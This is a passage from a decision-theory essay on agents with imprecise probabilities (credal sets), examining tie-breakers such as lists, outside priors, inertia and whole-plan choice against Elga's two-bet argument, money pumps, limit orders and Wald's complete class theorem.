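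Their example is an arbitrator choosing among three allocations, a, b and c. Allocation c is better than a for everyone concerned (it *Pareto dominates* a), but neither allocation in any other pair dominates the other. The arbitrator thinks a is fairer than b and b is fairer than c, but considers fairness only when the Pareto criterion doesn't decide between two allocations. The arbitrator therefore picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. This is the same cycle as with x, y and x+, with the Pareto criterion in place of unanimity and fairness in place of the list.

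When all three allocations are available, the arbitrator picks b, because c eliminates a, and b is fairer than c. If c becomes unavailable, the arbitrator switches to a, although c was not the pick. Similarly, the agent with the list takes y from the full menu and x from the menu of x and y. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that an agent that picks y when x is available never picks x when y is available.

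Manzini and Mariotti show that shortlist methods still rule out a good deal. A choice rule is a shortlist method exactly when it satisfies two conditions. First, if the agent picks an option from each of two menus, it also picks that option from the two menus combined. Second, if the agent picks x over y, both when they are the only options and in some larger menu, it doesn't pick y from any menu between those two. By the first condition, an agent that chooses B over A and B over C must also choose B from the menu of all three.

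Two of their results bear on the objection. The first is that shortlist methods differ from ordinary maximization only if the first relation is incomplete, so a credal set that ranked every pair could not produce a cycle. The second is that any shortlist method that violates the weak axiom produces a cycle in choices between pairs. An agent with a list therefore either can be caught in a cycle or behaves exactly as though it had one complete and transitive ranking.

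An observer can also tell from the choices what each stage did. Horan (2016), in *A Simple Model of Two-Stage Choice*, studies shortlist methods in which both relations are transitive, as they are for the agent with the list, and shows how to recover the relations from reversals in choice. The agent takes x when the menu is x and y, but takes y when the menu also includes x+. If x had survived the first stage, it would still have beaten y on the list, so x+ must have eliminated x. An observer who knows that the agent uses a shortlist can thus detect the unanimous preference for x+ over x separately from the list, though this reveals only one comparison and not the set of probabilities behind it.

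Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, the working paper that preceded their article, argue that the arbitrator is consistent in one good sense, because the criteria and their order stay the same for every menu. That is a fair defense of the arbitrator's reasoning, but it doesn't protect an agent from the trader, who relies on the procedure staying the same.

### A prior from outside the set

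Instead of a list, the agent could use a probability function q, which it consults only when the members of its credal set disagree. If q belongs to the set, q agrees whenever the members are unanimous, so the agent always acts on q. But q may lie outside the set, for example if the set came from a panel of experts and q from another source.

With two states, using a probability q from outside the set makes little difference. Suppose the set's probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8 and q gives H a probability of 0.9. The expected value of a bet on H changes at a constant rate as the probability of H rises, so it crosses zero at most once, at the bet's break-even probability.

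- If the break-even probability is between 0.1 and 0.8, the set is split and the agent follows q. But 0.8 and 0.9 are on the same side of the break-even point, so they favor the same answer.
- If it is between 0.8 and 0.9, the whole set agrees, including 0.8, and the agent goes against q.
- If it is anywhere else, or if the bet never breaks even, the set and q all agree.

In each case the agent chooses as a Bayesian who assigns H a probability of 0.8 would. The same is true for larger menus, where the agent compares the options in pairs. The agent therefore takes the earlier bet that loses $15 if H is true and wins $85 if it is false, while an agent that always acts on 0.9 turns it down.

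So a single prior reproduces the agent's behavior, but that prior is the endpoint of the set nearest to q, and the tie-breaker only determines which endpoint that is. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 would change nothing. Lowering the top of the set from 0.8 to 0.7 would change the agent's answer to every bet that breaks even between 0.7 and 0.8.

With three states, the match can fail. Suppose the set contains every probability function that gives each state at least 0.2, and let q be (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The corners of the set are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Every other member is a weighted average of these, so a bet's highest and lowest expected values occur at corners. The table gives the expected value, in dollars, of two bets and the package combining them.

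| Bet (payoff in each state) | First corner | Second corner | Third corner | Under q | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 3, −7) | −0.20 | +0.60 | −3.40 | +0.70 | accepts, by q |
| B: (1, −7, 3) | −0.20 | −3.40 | +0.60 | +0.70 | accepts, by q |
| A and B together: (2, −4, −4) | −0.40 | −2.80 | −2.80 | +1.40 | declines unanimously |
| Together, plus $0.30: (2.30, −3.70, −3.70) | −0.10 | −2.50 | −2.50 | +1.70 | declines unanimously |

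The agent accepts each bet alone but refuses the two together, even with 30 cents added. No prior fits these choices. If A and B each have an expected value of at least zero, so does their sum. The sum's expected value is 6p₁ − 4, where p₁ is the probability of the first state, so p₁ must be at least 2/3. Refusing the two bets with the 30 cents added requires 6p₁ − 3.70 to be at most zero, so p₁ can be at most about 0.617. The 30 cents are needed for the proof because without them a Bayesian with the prior (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) would be indifferent to all three bets and could make the same choices.

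A third state matters because it can prevent any single prior from matching the agent on every bet. Suppose a prior π did match it. The agent accepts any bet that q and at least one member c of the set both favor, so π must favor it too. By the separating-hyperplane argument behind the test, π must lie on the line segment between q and c, for every c in the set. Since the agent obeys unanimity, π must also lie in the closed convex hull of the set. Both conditions can hold only if the whole set lies on one straight line with q, and then π is the member nearest to q. With two states, all probability functions lie on one line, so a matching prior always exists. With three states, no prior matches the agent if the set spreads out in two dimensions.

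Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a class of preferences that includes this agent's. Their decision maker has several selves, each with its own set of probability functions, and regards f as at least as good as g if, for at least one self, f is at least as good as g on every function in that self's set. For this agent, one self has the credal set, and for each member c of the credal set, another self has the set of all functions on the line between q and c.

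Nakamura and Yanagita prove that if every two of these sets overlap, the agent's comparisons with sure amounts never conflict. For instance, the agent can't regard a gamble as at least as good as $200 and no better than $100. These sets do overlap, because any two of the lines share q, and the line to c shares c with the credal set. So each bet has a single cash value for the agent, which is its expected value under q, moved to the nearest end of the credal set's range of expected values if it falls outside. They also prove that with only two states, a complete preference of this class that never conflicts about sure amounts must come from a single prior, which agrees with the result for H.

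With three states, the cash values don't add up. A is worth 60 cents to the agent and so is B, since q's 70 cents is above the set's maximum in both cases, but the two together are worth minus 40 cents. A trader can use these prices against an agent that takes offers as they come:

- the agent buys A for $0.59;
- it buys B for $0.59;
- it pays $0.39 to give both back.

It is then $1.57 poorer whichever state occurs. The credal set doesn't reliably protect the agent from the package, which loses $4 in two states out of three and is unfavorable under every member of the set. The agent refuses the package when it is offered whole, but ends up holding it if someone offers it in two halves.

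To check how much each part of the agent contributes, we keep q fixed at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) in the next table and vary the least probability that the set gives to each state.

| Least probability for each state | A or B alone, over the set | A and B together, over the set | Agent's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5.20 to +1.80 | −3.40 to +0.80 | accepts A, B and the package |
| 0.2 | −3.40 to +0.60 | −2.80 to −0.40 | accepts A and B, declines the package |
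| 0.3 | −1.60 to −0.60 | −2.20 to −1.60 | declines all three |

With the same tie-breaker, the agent goes from accepting everything to accepting nothing. If we instead keep the least probability at 0.2 and change q to (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the agent accepts A, declines B, and still declines the package. So the objection is wrong here about where the behavior comes from. The set rules out the package, which the tie-breaker alone would accept, and the tie-breaker decides A and B, so we need both to explain the agent's choices.

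### Avoiding cycles

The list and the outside prior both fail because of how the tie-breaker's choices combine with the set's preferences, not because those preferences are incomplete. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither complete preferences nor fully transitive ones. In his example, a teacher knows only a range for each student's scores. The teacher ranks Ann above Bob, since Ann is definitely better at maths and not clearly worse at English. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol equal, since each is better at one subject. But Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked, whereas transitivity would require ranking Ann above Carol.

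Bradley thinks the right requirement is *Suzumura consistency*, which forbids any chain of options in which each is at least as good as the next and the last is strictly better than the first. The teacher meets this requirement as long as Carol doesn't rank above or equal to Ann. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that a preference relation can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking that preserves all of its preferences exactly when it is consistent in this sense.

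Unanimous preference over a fixed credal set is transitive, so its gaps can always be filled without creating a cycle. But the list creates one by adding "x over y" and "y over x+" to the unanimous preference for x+ over x. Bradley gives a pairwise cycle of this form as an example of choices that his preference-based rule cannot rationalize.

He also notes that agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences are not vulnerable to money pumps. The agent with the list has consistent unanimous preferences and still lost 90 cents to the trader, but the trader relied on two swaps that the agent made without preferring either. Bradley allows for such choices. He says that preferences can explain why an agent did not choose some options but usually not why it chose a particular one, which may depend on framing, salience or convention. On this view the agent's preferences are not at fault, but the agent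 still lost money, so the safety concern remains.

So a tie-breaker avoids cycles exactly when its choices and the unanimous preferences all fit into one complete, transitive ranking. In practice it needs three properties:

- It settles each pair in the same way whatever else is on the menu.
- It carries over improvements. If it picks x over y, and every member of the set prefers x+ to x, then the agent must also pick x+ over y. The list x, y, x+ violates this.
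- Its choices never add up to something that unanimity reverses. The outside prior violates this, because it leads the agent from nothing to A, and from A to A and B together, when every member of the set prefers nothing to the package.

A list can avoid cycles without agreeing with unanimity everywhere. Of the six possible orders of x, y and x+, only x, y, x+ produces a cycle. The order x, x+, y puts x before x+ but produces no cycle, because the list isn't used to choose between those two. But an arbitrary list will probably produce a cycle somewhere. Given ten separate triples of this kind, a list in random order avoids all ten cycles with probability (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%.

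A more reliable method is to score the options so that one scores higher than another whenever every member of the credal set gives it a higher expected value, and then to take the permitted option with the highest score. The score can be an option's expected value under one member, or the average of its expected values under several. No cycle can arise, because scores are numbers. However, the elimination step is then redundant, since any option that unanimity would eliminate scores lower than some other option on the menu. The credal set influences behavior only by restricting which scores are allowed or by entering into the formula for the score.

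Such an agent still need not be a Bayesian. By the theorem on completions, if the agent also satisfies continuity and independence, its score ranks options as some single prior does. But a score can avoid cycles without satisfying independence. Whether agents with incomplete preferences would commit to a complete ranking at all is a separate dispute.

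## An agent that declines whenever its probabilities disagree

An agent can leave options unranked when its credal set doesn't rank them. It can treat doing nothing as the default and change course only when every member of the set favors the change. If the set's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, this agent chooses as a Bayesian with probability 0.8 for H would, as long as it is offered only bets against H. The two can choose differently once bets on H are also offered.

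### Two bets and a sure $5

Elga builds his case against imprecise probabilities on two bets, offered one right after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The agent knows in advance that both bets are coming, and its opinion about H does not change between them. Bet A is the $15 bet from the opening examples, with an expected gain between −$5 and $12.50 over the set. Bet B has an expected gain of 25p − 10, which ranges from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet has a positive expected gain on some probabilities in the set and a negative one on others, so the agent declines both and gains nothing. Accepting both would have won it $15 on one and lost it $10 on the other, for a sure gain of $5.

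A Bayesian declines A only if p is at least 0.6, and declines B only if p is at most 0.4, so no prior justifies declining both. In the test's terms, the payoff differences are (10, −15) for declining A and (−15, 10) for declining B, which add up to (−5, −5). A risk-averse Bayesian might decline either bet if it were offered alone, but as long as utility rises with money, accepting both is better than accepting neither.

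The next table keeps the tie-breaker fixed and varies the set.

| Range of p | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Agent's choices | Priors that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | −5 to +12.50 | −7.50 to +10 | declines both | none |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | +2.50 to +12.50 | −7.50 to +2.50 | accepts A only | 0.4 or less |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | −5 to +2.50 | +2.50 to +10 | accepts B only | 0.6 or more |
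| 0.45 to 0.55 | +1.25 to +3.75 | +1.25 to +3.75 | accepts both | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The refusals therefore depend on both the width of the set and the tie-breaker. Even an agent with the widest set would take both bets and win its $5 if it accepted whenever accepting was permitted.

Elga notes that a suitable pair of bets exists for any imprecise probability. Thinking of the bets as ticket trades shows why. Bet B is equivalent to buying a ticket for $10 that is worth $25 if H is true, and Bet A is equivalent to selling such a ticket for $15. If the ticket instead pays $100 when H is true, the agent buys only below $10 and sells only above $80. If one trader offers to sell it a ticket for $10.01 and another offers to buy one for $79.99, it declines both offers and turns down a certain profit of $69.98. If its probabilities ran from 0.44 to 0.46, the most it could turn down would be just under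 $2. The gap between its buying and selling prices matches the width of its interval, so an observer who finds both prices knows both ends of the interval.

A precise Bayesian with the same default can't imitate that gap. With a probability of 0.45, it is indifferent only at a price of exactly $45, so the default applies only at that price. Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, similarly argues that adding a tie-breaker to a single prior can't explain the preference for known odds in the urn with 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones. Bradley thinks the preference would still be appealing with 89 or 91 marbles in the urn, even though such a small change would break an exact tie.

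### A sure $4 and a coin flip

The agent can also depart from every Bayesian in a single decision. Suppose its probabilities for H run from 0.3 to 0.7, and it can have one of three things:

- $10 if H is true;
- $10 if H is false;
- a sure $4.

Each $10 bet has an expected value between $3 and $7. The sure $4 passes the unanimity rule because it beats the bet on H at p = 0.3 and the bet against H at p = 0.7. If the agent already has the $4, it keeps it. But the $4 is not the best option under any prior, because for any p one of the two bets is worth at least $5. The $4 pays $6 less than the bet on H if H is true and $4 more if H is false, and the reverse holds for the bet against H. These differences add up to −$2 whether or not H is true. The sure 2.35 in Troffaes's coin example was not the best option under any prior either.

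Suppose the agent may also toss a fair coin to decide between the two bets. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 × 10p + 0.5 × 10(1 − p), or $5, whatever p is. This is more than $4 under every probability in the set, so unanimity eliminates the $4.

Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, credit this move to Howard Raiffa, who in 1961 answered Daniel Ellsberg's urn examples with a coin flip. They explain why it works in general using a lemma by David Pearce, which implies that in a finite decision problem, any option that is best under no prior is worse in every state than some random mixture of the others. They extend the result to credal sets by showing that if an option survives the unanimity rule against every mixture, then some prior in the closed convex hull of the set makes it best. So if the agent can randomize freely over its menu, the objector is right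 about single decisions.

The agent must also abide by the toss. Suppose the coin selects the bet on H, and someone then offers $4 for that bet. The bet is worth between $3 and $7, so the agent's probabilities disagree about whether to sell. It therefore declines by default and keeps the bet, as required.

Tossing a coin doesn't help with Elga's bets when they are offered one at a time. Tossing a coin to decide whether to accept A halves the expected gain at every p without changing its sign, so the agent's probabilities still disagree. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would be worth $2.50 at every p, but the agent could do this only if both bets were offered together.

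### Is it irrational to decline both?

Elga's main premise is that any perfectly rational agent in his setup will accept at least one of the bets. He admits he has no further argument for it. He asks readers to picture an agent that cares only about money, knows exactly what is coming, and still turns down both bets. He expects them to agree that something has gone wrong. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, agrees, and thinks no special sense of "irrational" is needed to say so.

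Levi accepts the refusals, because he denies that choices in separate problems must be best under the same probability. Elga also quotes Teddy Seidenfeld's remark that "cowards may be rational." Seidenfeld was commenting on General George Marshall's supposed definition of a coward as someone who would refuse a bet on an event and a bet against it, both at odds of 1 to 2.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler asks what could support Elga's premise besides intuition. An obvious candidate is the principle that nobody should choose an act if another available act does better in every state. But the agent never has both "accept both bets" and "accept neither" as options in the same choice. It chooses whether to take A and then whether to take B, so the principle doesn't rule out either refusal.

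Chandler then weakens the premise by adding conditions about what the agent knows. The agent must know its own credal set, remember what it did about A, and be certain that it will choose rationally later and that its opinion about H will stay the same. Chandler proves that, under these conditions, an agent that follows the worst-case rule (choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest) accepts at least one bet. Sahlin and Weirich also defend the worst-case rule in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule escapes his criticism.

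But Chandler also proves that unanimity and E-admissibility violate even the weaker premise. Mahtani explains why foresight doesn't help an agent that follows such permissive rules. The rules allow the agent to accept or decline B whatever it did about A, so it can't work out in advance what it will do.

A deterministic tie-breaker removes this uncertainty, but the agent still passes up the $5. Whether or not it holds A, adding B changes its payoff by +$15 if H is true and −$10 if H is false, and its probabilities disagree about whether to accept that change. The agent can foresee that it will decline B either way, so its decision about A is a choice between A alone and nothing, and it declines A as well. It knows before the first offer that it will end up without the $5.

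Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that without them agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. By one standard they reject, an agent has gone wrong whenever some other sequence of choices would have left it better off. They think this standard is no use to an agent deciding what to do, which should make the best decision it can at the time. That seems right for an agent that recognizes the pattern only in hindsight, but it is less convincing for Elga's agent, which could see the better sequence from the start.

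Other philosophers accept Elga's premise and look for a rule that satisfies it. Sud (2014) observes that most replies contest one of Elga's constraints on decision rules, but argues that some rule can meet them all. As Bradley describes it, Sud's rule tells the agent to avoid any act belonging to a sequence that isn't best according to any probability function in the agent's set. Declining A belongs to such a sequence, since the agent might then decline B. Accepting A doesn't belong to one, so the agent must accept A. Susanna Rinard also thinks it is definitely wrong to decline both, but she thinks it is indeterminate whether the agent may decline A and indeterminate whether it may decline B.

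Bradley shows that these rules, like Moss's, can't make sense of a steady preference for known odds in the urn case. If a rule allows only sequences that are best according to some member of the set, then a Bayesian could choose any sequence it allows.

This conflict is unavoidable. By the test for priors, any choices that fit no prior lead to a sure loss, at least when some of them are repeated or made at higher stakes. So a defender who wants the credal set to produce behavior that no Bayesian shares must accept losses like the missing $5 somewhere, but can still argue about which losses are tolerable.

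Mahtani raises a different problem, with the tie-breaker itself. She thinks unstable betting is characteristic of imprecise belief. Someone with no settled view about whether it will rain in London on a distant New Year's Day might on one whim pay 45 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it does, and on another refuse. A rule that fixes the answer in every case therefore misrepresents the state of mind it was meant to describe. This counts against the constantly declining agent as a description of people, but not against building such an agent, and a designer might want the stability.

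### Letting choices narrow the set

The agent could avoid the loss by letting its choices change its credal set. Elga considers a proposal on which an agent, after acting, drops every probability that didn't support the act. After declining A, only the probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 remain. Bet B is then worth between $5 and $10, so the agent accepts it.

Elga objects, as with the rain poncho, that the agent would be changing its mind about H without new evidence. Mahtani adds a case in which a bookie offers two tickets that each pay a dollar if it rains, one for 50 cents and one for 51. You buy both on a whim. Five minutes later the bookie tells you the slips have blown away and offers the same tickets again. Mahtani thinks a rational person with an imprecise belief might now refuse both, but if the first purchase had narrowed that belief, refusing the 50-cent ticket would be irrational.

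Narrowing also makes the agent less cautious. Before it declined A, a bet against H, it would have refused to risk $14 to win $10 on H, a bet whose expected value ranged from −$11.60 to $5.20. Immediately after declining A, it accepts the bet on H, because the lowest expected value is now 40 cents. If B had come first, the agent would have declined it, kept only the probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4, and then accepted A. No single prior fits both histories, though each fits some prior. As more offers arrive, the set keeps shrinking, and the agent comes to resemble one that picked a single probability at the start, except that the order of the offers determines that probability.

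### Investors who keep what they have

Economists call this tie-breaker inertia. In Truman Bewley's theory, a person prefers one option to another only if it is better under every prior in a set. Bewley also assumes that people keep the status quo unless they prefer some alternative to it.

Inertia can lead the agent to turn down a sure gain, but it keeps the agent from accepting a series of bets that loses money in every state, provided the agent conditions each member of its set as evidence arrives. Each bet has a positive expected value under every member when the agent accepts it, so the whole series has a positive expected value under every member from the outset. The three trades that cost the re-picking agent $2.48 would therefore not work on this agent, and neither would the trader's cycle that costs the agent with a list 90 cents.

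But turning down a gain is harmless only if the starting position is acceptable. Suppose the agent starts out owing someone else the payoffs of both of Elga's bets, A and B, so it is sure to lose $5. Someone offers to release it from A for free. This would change its payoff exactly as accepting A would, so its probabilities disagree and it declines. It also declines to be released from B, and loses $5 that it could have kept.

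Inertia also makes two agents with the same beliefs behave differently. An agent that already owns the $100 ticket on H keeps it at any price from $10 to $80, and an agent without a ticket doesn't buy one at any of those prices. If no option counts as doing nothing, the tie-breaker doesn't select one.

The economists James Dow and Sérgio da Costa Werlang used a gap of this kind in 1992 to explain why many people stay out of the stock market. In the version Greinecker and Kuzmics present, an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and the investor's probability that it will be worth 1 ranges from β₁ to β₂. The investor buys at prices up to β₁ − (1 − β₁), sells short (sells an asset they don't own) at prices of β₂ − (1 − β₂) or more, and does nothing in between. If the probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.8, the investor doesn't trade at any price between −0.8 and 0.6. A risk-neutral expected-utility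 maximizer refrains at one price at most.

Dow and Werlang's investor follows the worst-case rule. For an investor with no position who considers a single trade at a known price, this rule leads to the same choice as inertia, because the lowest expected gain is positive exactly when the expected gain is positive under every probability in the set.

### When the price is not known in advance

Greinecker and Kuzmics show that the gap disappears if investors use *limit orders*, which specify how much to buy or sell at each price before anyone knows what the price will be.

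Two prices are enough to show why. Suppose the price of the $100 ticket on H will be either $30 or $60, with equal probability, and that the price has nothing to do with whether H is true. The agent's probabilities for H again run from 0.1 to 0.8. If it learns the price before it decides, it doesn't trade, because at either price the members disagree about buying and about selling. But an order to buy at $30 and sell at $60 has an expected gain of

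0.5 × (100p − 30) + 0.5 × (60 − 100p) = $15,

whatever p is. Every member prefers this order to one that never trades, so unanimity eliminates the latter. The uncertain price plays the same part as the coin in the earlier example. The agent is as likely to end up betting on H as against it, so its disagreement about H cancels out.

The same argument applies to an order that reproduces the no-trade range. Let the price be equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, and compare two orders:

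- buy below $10, sell above $80, and do nothing in between;
- buy below $45 and sell above $45.

The orders differ only at prices between $10 and $80. In that range, the second order buys at an average price of $27.50 with probability 0.35 and sells at an average of $62.50 with the same probability. Its expected advantage is 0.35 × ($62.50 − $27.50) = $12.25, whether or not H is true. A Bayesian who assigns H a probability of 0.45 would also place the second order.

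In their simple example, Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that for any order without a single cutoff, some cutoff order does better whatever the asset turns out to be worth. Their general result covers risk-averse investors, unknown price distributions and prices that carry information about the asset. It applies to the worst-case rule, Bewley's unanimity ordering and most other standard models of aversion to unknown odds. Any limit order such an investor could choose is also best for some expected-utility maximizer with the same attitude to risk. If the investor respects unanimity over a closed and convex credal set, that maximizer's belief belongs to the set.

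The credal set still limits which orders the agent can place. In this example, unanimity permits any cutoff from $10 to $80, and the agent needs a tie-breaker to choose one. The theorem also concerns only a single order. If the agent places an order with a cutoff of $30 on one day and $60 on another, each order is one that some Bayesian would place, but no single Bayesian would place both.

The investor also has to leave the order in place once the price appears. If the price is $30, the lowest expected gain from buying is −$20, so an investor who applied the worst-case rule again would cancel the purchase. Greinecker and Kuzmics therefore describe limit orders as commitment devices. An agent with inertia that treats the standing order as the status quo doesn't need one, because its probabilities disagree about whether to cancel. Dow and Werlang's argument still applies to an investor who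 faces a single known price and had no earlier opportunity to place an order.

A refusal to trade at any price can also be Bayesian if prices carry information. Greinecker and Kuzmics describe an expected-utility maximizer who thinks the market is efficient, so the asset's expected value always equals its price. In the two-price example, this person would give H a probability of 0.3 if the price is $30 and 0.6 if it is $60. They never expect to gain from a trade, and a single joint prior over prices and H explains all their refusals. Elga rules out this kind of explanation by stipulating that the agent's opinion about H stays the same throughout. Without that stipulation, a Bayesian could decline both bets by taking the offer of A as evidence for H and the offer of B as evidence against it.

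## An agent that chooses a whole plan in advance

The agent that declines whenever its probabilities disagree loses $5 on Elga's bets because it judges each bet separately. Suppose that it instead compares complete plans before the first offer and then carries out the one it chooses. The agent knows that Bet A and Bet B are both coming, so it has four plans, where p is the probability of H:

| Plan | If H is true | If H is false | Expected payoff | Best when p is |
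|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| A only | −10 | +15 | 15 − 25p | 0.4 or less |
| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| B only | +15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | 0.6 or more |

Both pays $5 more than Neither whatever p is, so the unanimity rule eliminates Neither. An agent whose probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8 may choose any of the other three plans. If it still treats doing nothing as the default, it takes both bets, because Both is the only plan with a higher expected payoff than Neither on every probability in its credal set. When the agent applies the cautious tie-breaker to plans, it no longer misses out on the $5, and it acts like a Bayesian whose probability for H is between 0.4 and 0.6.

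The next table uses a bolder tie-breaker. It picks the permitted plan with the largest possible win, or the first one listed if several plans share that win.

| Range of p | Plans that unanimity permits | Agent's choice | Priors that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | A only, Both, B only | A only | 0.4 or less |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | A only | A only | 0.4 or less |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Both | Both | 0.4 to 0.6 |
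| 0.5 to 0.8 | Both, B only | B only | 0.6 or more |

The set still affects what the agent does, but in every row some prior fits the choice.

### Wald's theorem

This is an instance of the *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved. Wald studied rules that fix what a statistician will decide after each possible observation, so his rules are plans. The *risk* of a rule in a state of the world is its expected loss if that state is the true one. A *Bayes rule* minimizes average risk for some prior over the states. Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) showed that, under some weak conditions, for any rule, some Bayes rule has a risk at least as low in every state.

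The result is sharper when there are finitely many states, observations and acts. Call a plan *undominated* if no other plan, including a random mixture of plans, gives at least as much expected utility in every state and more in some. In the finite case, a plan is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some prior that assigns every state positive probability. *Statistical Inference Lecture Four* (Shaw 2019) presents the theorem for finite sets of states and observations.

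We can plot each plan for Elga's bets as a point, with its payoff if H is true on the horizontal axis and its payoff if H is false on the vertical axis. An agent that randomizes among the four plans can attain any point in the quadrilateral with those plans as its corners. The quadrilateral's upper right boundary runs from A only at (−10, 15) through Both at (5, 5) to B only at (15, −10).

No attainable point lies above and to the right of an undominated plan on this boundary. So, as in the proof of the test for priors, a straight line through the plan separates the quadrilateral from the region of better points, and the line's slope gives the prior.

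The edges of the quadrilateral give the thresholds in the first table. Along the edge from A only to Both, the agent gains $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false, which is an even trade when 15p = 10(1 − p), so p = 0.4. Along the edge from Both to B only, the agent gains $10 if H is true and loses $15 if it is false, which is an even trade at p = 0.6. A line through Both with a slope between those of the two edges touches the quadrilateral nowhere else, so Both is the best plan for every p between 0.4 and 0.6.

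Randomization matters here, as it did with the sure $4. Suppose the bookmaker charges $3 to anyone who takes both bets, so that Both pays only $2. Then no prior makes Both the best plan, because at every p either A only or B only is worth at least $2.50. An agent that can toss a fair coin between those two will reject Both. An agent that can't randomize might choose Both, which no Bayesian would choose.

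With infinitely many states, the theorem needs extra conditions. For example, *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) assumes that the set of states is compact, that each rule's risk varies continuously from state to state, and that the set of attainable risks contains its lower boundary. Under weaker conditions, an undominated plan may not be best for any prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the general result that such a plan is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules. A standard example is the sample mean, used to estimate the unknown center of a bell curve, which is the limit of the Bayes estimates as the prior spreads out over the whole number line. The exception matters little for the objection, since Bayesians can still come as close to such a plan as they like.

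The theorem also covers plans in which the agent learns something. The earlier coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and q is the probability that it is heads-heavy. The agent sees one toss and can then pay $25 for a ticket that returns $100 if the coin is heads-heavy.

| Plan | Expected payoff if heads-heavy | Expected payoff if tails-heavy | Best when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0.036 or less |
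| Buy only after heads | +67.50 | −2.50 | 0.036 to 0.75 |
| Buy only after tails | +7.50 | −22.50 | never |
| Always buy | +75 | −25 | 0.75 or more |

If the agent's probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.8, unanimity permits two plans, buying only after heads and always buying. Whichever plan the agent chooses, a single prior accounts for what it does after heads and after tails. An agent that chose among plans would also never have made the three trades that cost the re-picking agent $2.48, because doing nothing pays more in every state.

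So the objection holds within a single plan. If the agent can randomize and never chooses a dominated plan, some Bayesian would choose the same plan and so act the same way at every step.

An observer who sees only an agent's acts learns less than one who sees its whole plan. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) studies sequences of acts by an agent that may receive information along the way. It proves that some prior and some stream of information rationalize a sequence exactly when the sequence is not "truly dominated". A sequence is truly dominated if some rule for replacing acts, based only on the acts so far, never makes any sequence worse and makes this one strictly better.

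Declining both of Elga's bets passes this test. A rule that changed the refusal of A to an acceptance would have to do so before the agent answered B, and it would harm an agent that went on to accept B alone. A Bayesian who got evidence against H between the offers could also refuse both bets, but Elga's setup rules out such evidence.

### Monday and Tuesday

Suppose the agent with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8 and a taste for large wins faces Elga's two bets on Monday. It chooses A only, which is best when p is at most 0.4. On Tuesday someone unexpectedly offers it a bet that pays $10 if H is true and loses $15 otherwise. The expected gain is 25p − 15, which is positive for some of the agent's probabilities and negative for others. The agent treats the offer as a new problem and accepts because its tie-breaker favors the possible $10 win. Accepting is best only when p is at least 0.6.

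No prior fits the agent's choices on both days. The payoff differences used in the test are (−15, +10) for choosing A only over Both and (+10, −15) for accepting Tuesday's bet, which add up to (−5, −5). The agent's bets cancel out and leave it with $0, whereas taking both bets on Monday and declining on Tuesday would have given it $5.

Each day's plan was undominated, so the theorem gives a prior for each. It doesn't give one for the two days together, because the agent never compared plans that covered both. If the agent had known about Tuesday's bet in advance, it would have chosen among eight plans, and its tie-breaker would have selected B and Tuesday's bet, which together win or lose $25 and are best when p is at least 0.6. Knowing about the bet in advance would therefore have changed what the agent did on Monday, even with the same credal set and tie-breaker.

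Whether the objection succeeds then depends on how much of the agent's life counts as one problem. If all of it does, the theorem gives one prior for everything, and the objection succeeds completely. If every offer is its own problem, the agent may match a Bayesian with a different prior each time. But an agent can rarely write a plan for its whole life. Twenty yes-or-no offers allow 1,048,576 combinations of answers, even if the agent learns nothing along the way. The practical way to choose among so many is to pick one probability function at the start and follow it, which makes the agent a Bayesian directly.

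An agent could take a middle course and treat each new offer as a continuation of the old problem, remembering what it passed up. On Tuesday it would decline the bet, since accepting would leave it with $0 when it could have had $5. Its choices would again fit a prior of 0.4 or less. But it would be declining because of what it did on Monday, although its opinion about H had not changed.

### Should a past choice matter?

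Elga thinks this kind of dependence on the past is a mistake. He considers a proposal he calls *Plan*, on which an agent with imprecise beliefs forms a plan whenever it acts. The plan makes its later acts cohere with the first, and the agent carries it out unless something unforeseen happens. An agent that declines A thereby plans to accept B. He also considers *Sequence*, which forbids declining both bets but permits each refusal considered on its own.

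Elga's objection to both proposals involves Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise opinion about rain. In one situation she has declined A and now faces B. In the other, nobody offered her A. Her beliefs about rain are the same in both situations, and so are the effects on her wealth of accepting or declining B. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in the first situation but not in the second. If someone replies that declining would break her plan, Elga answers that by stipulation she doesn't mind breaking plans, and he finds a bare rule against breaking them about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors.

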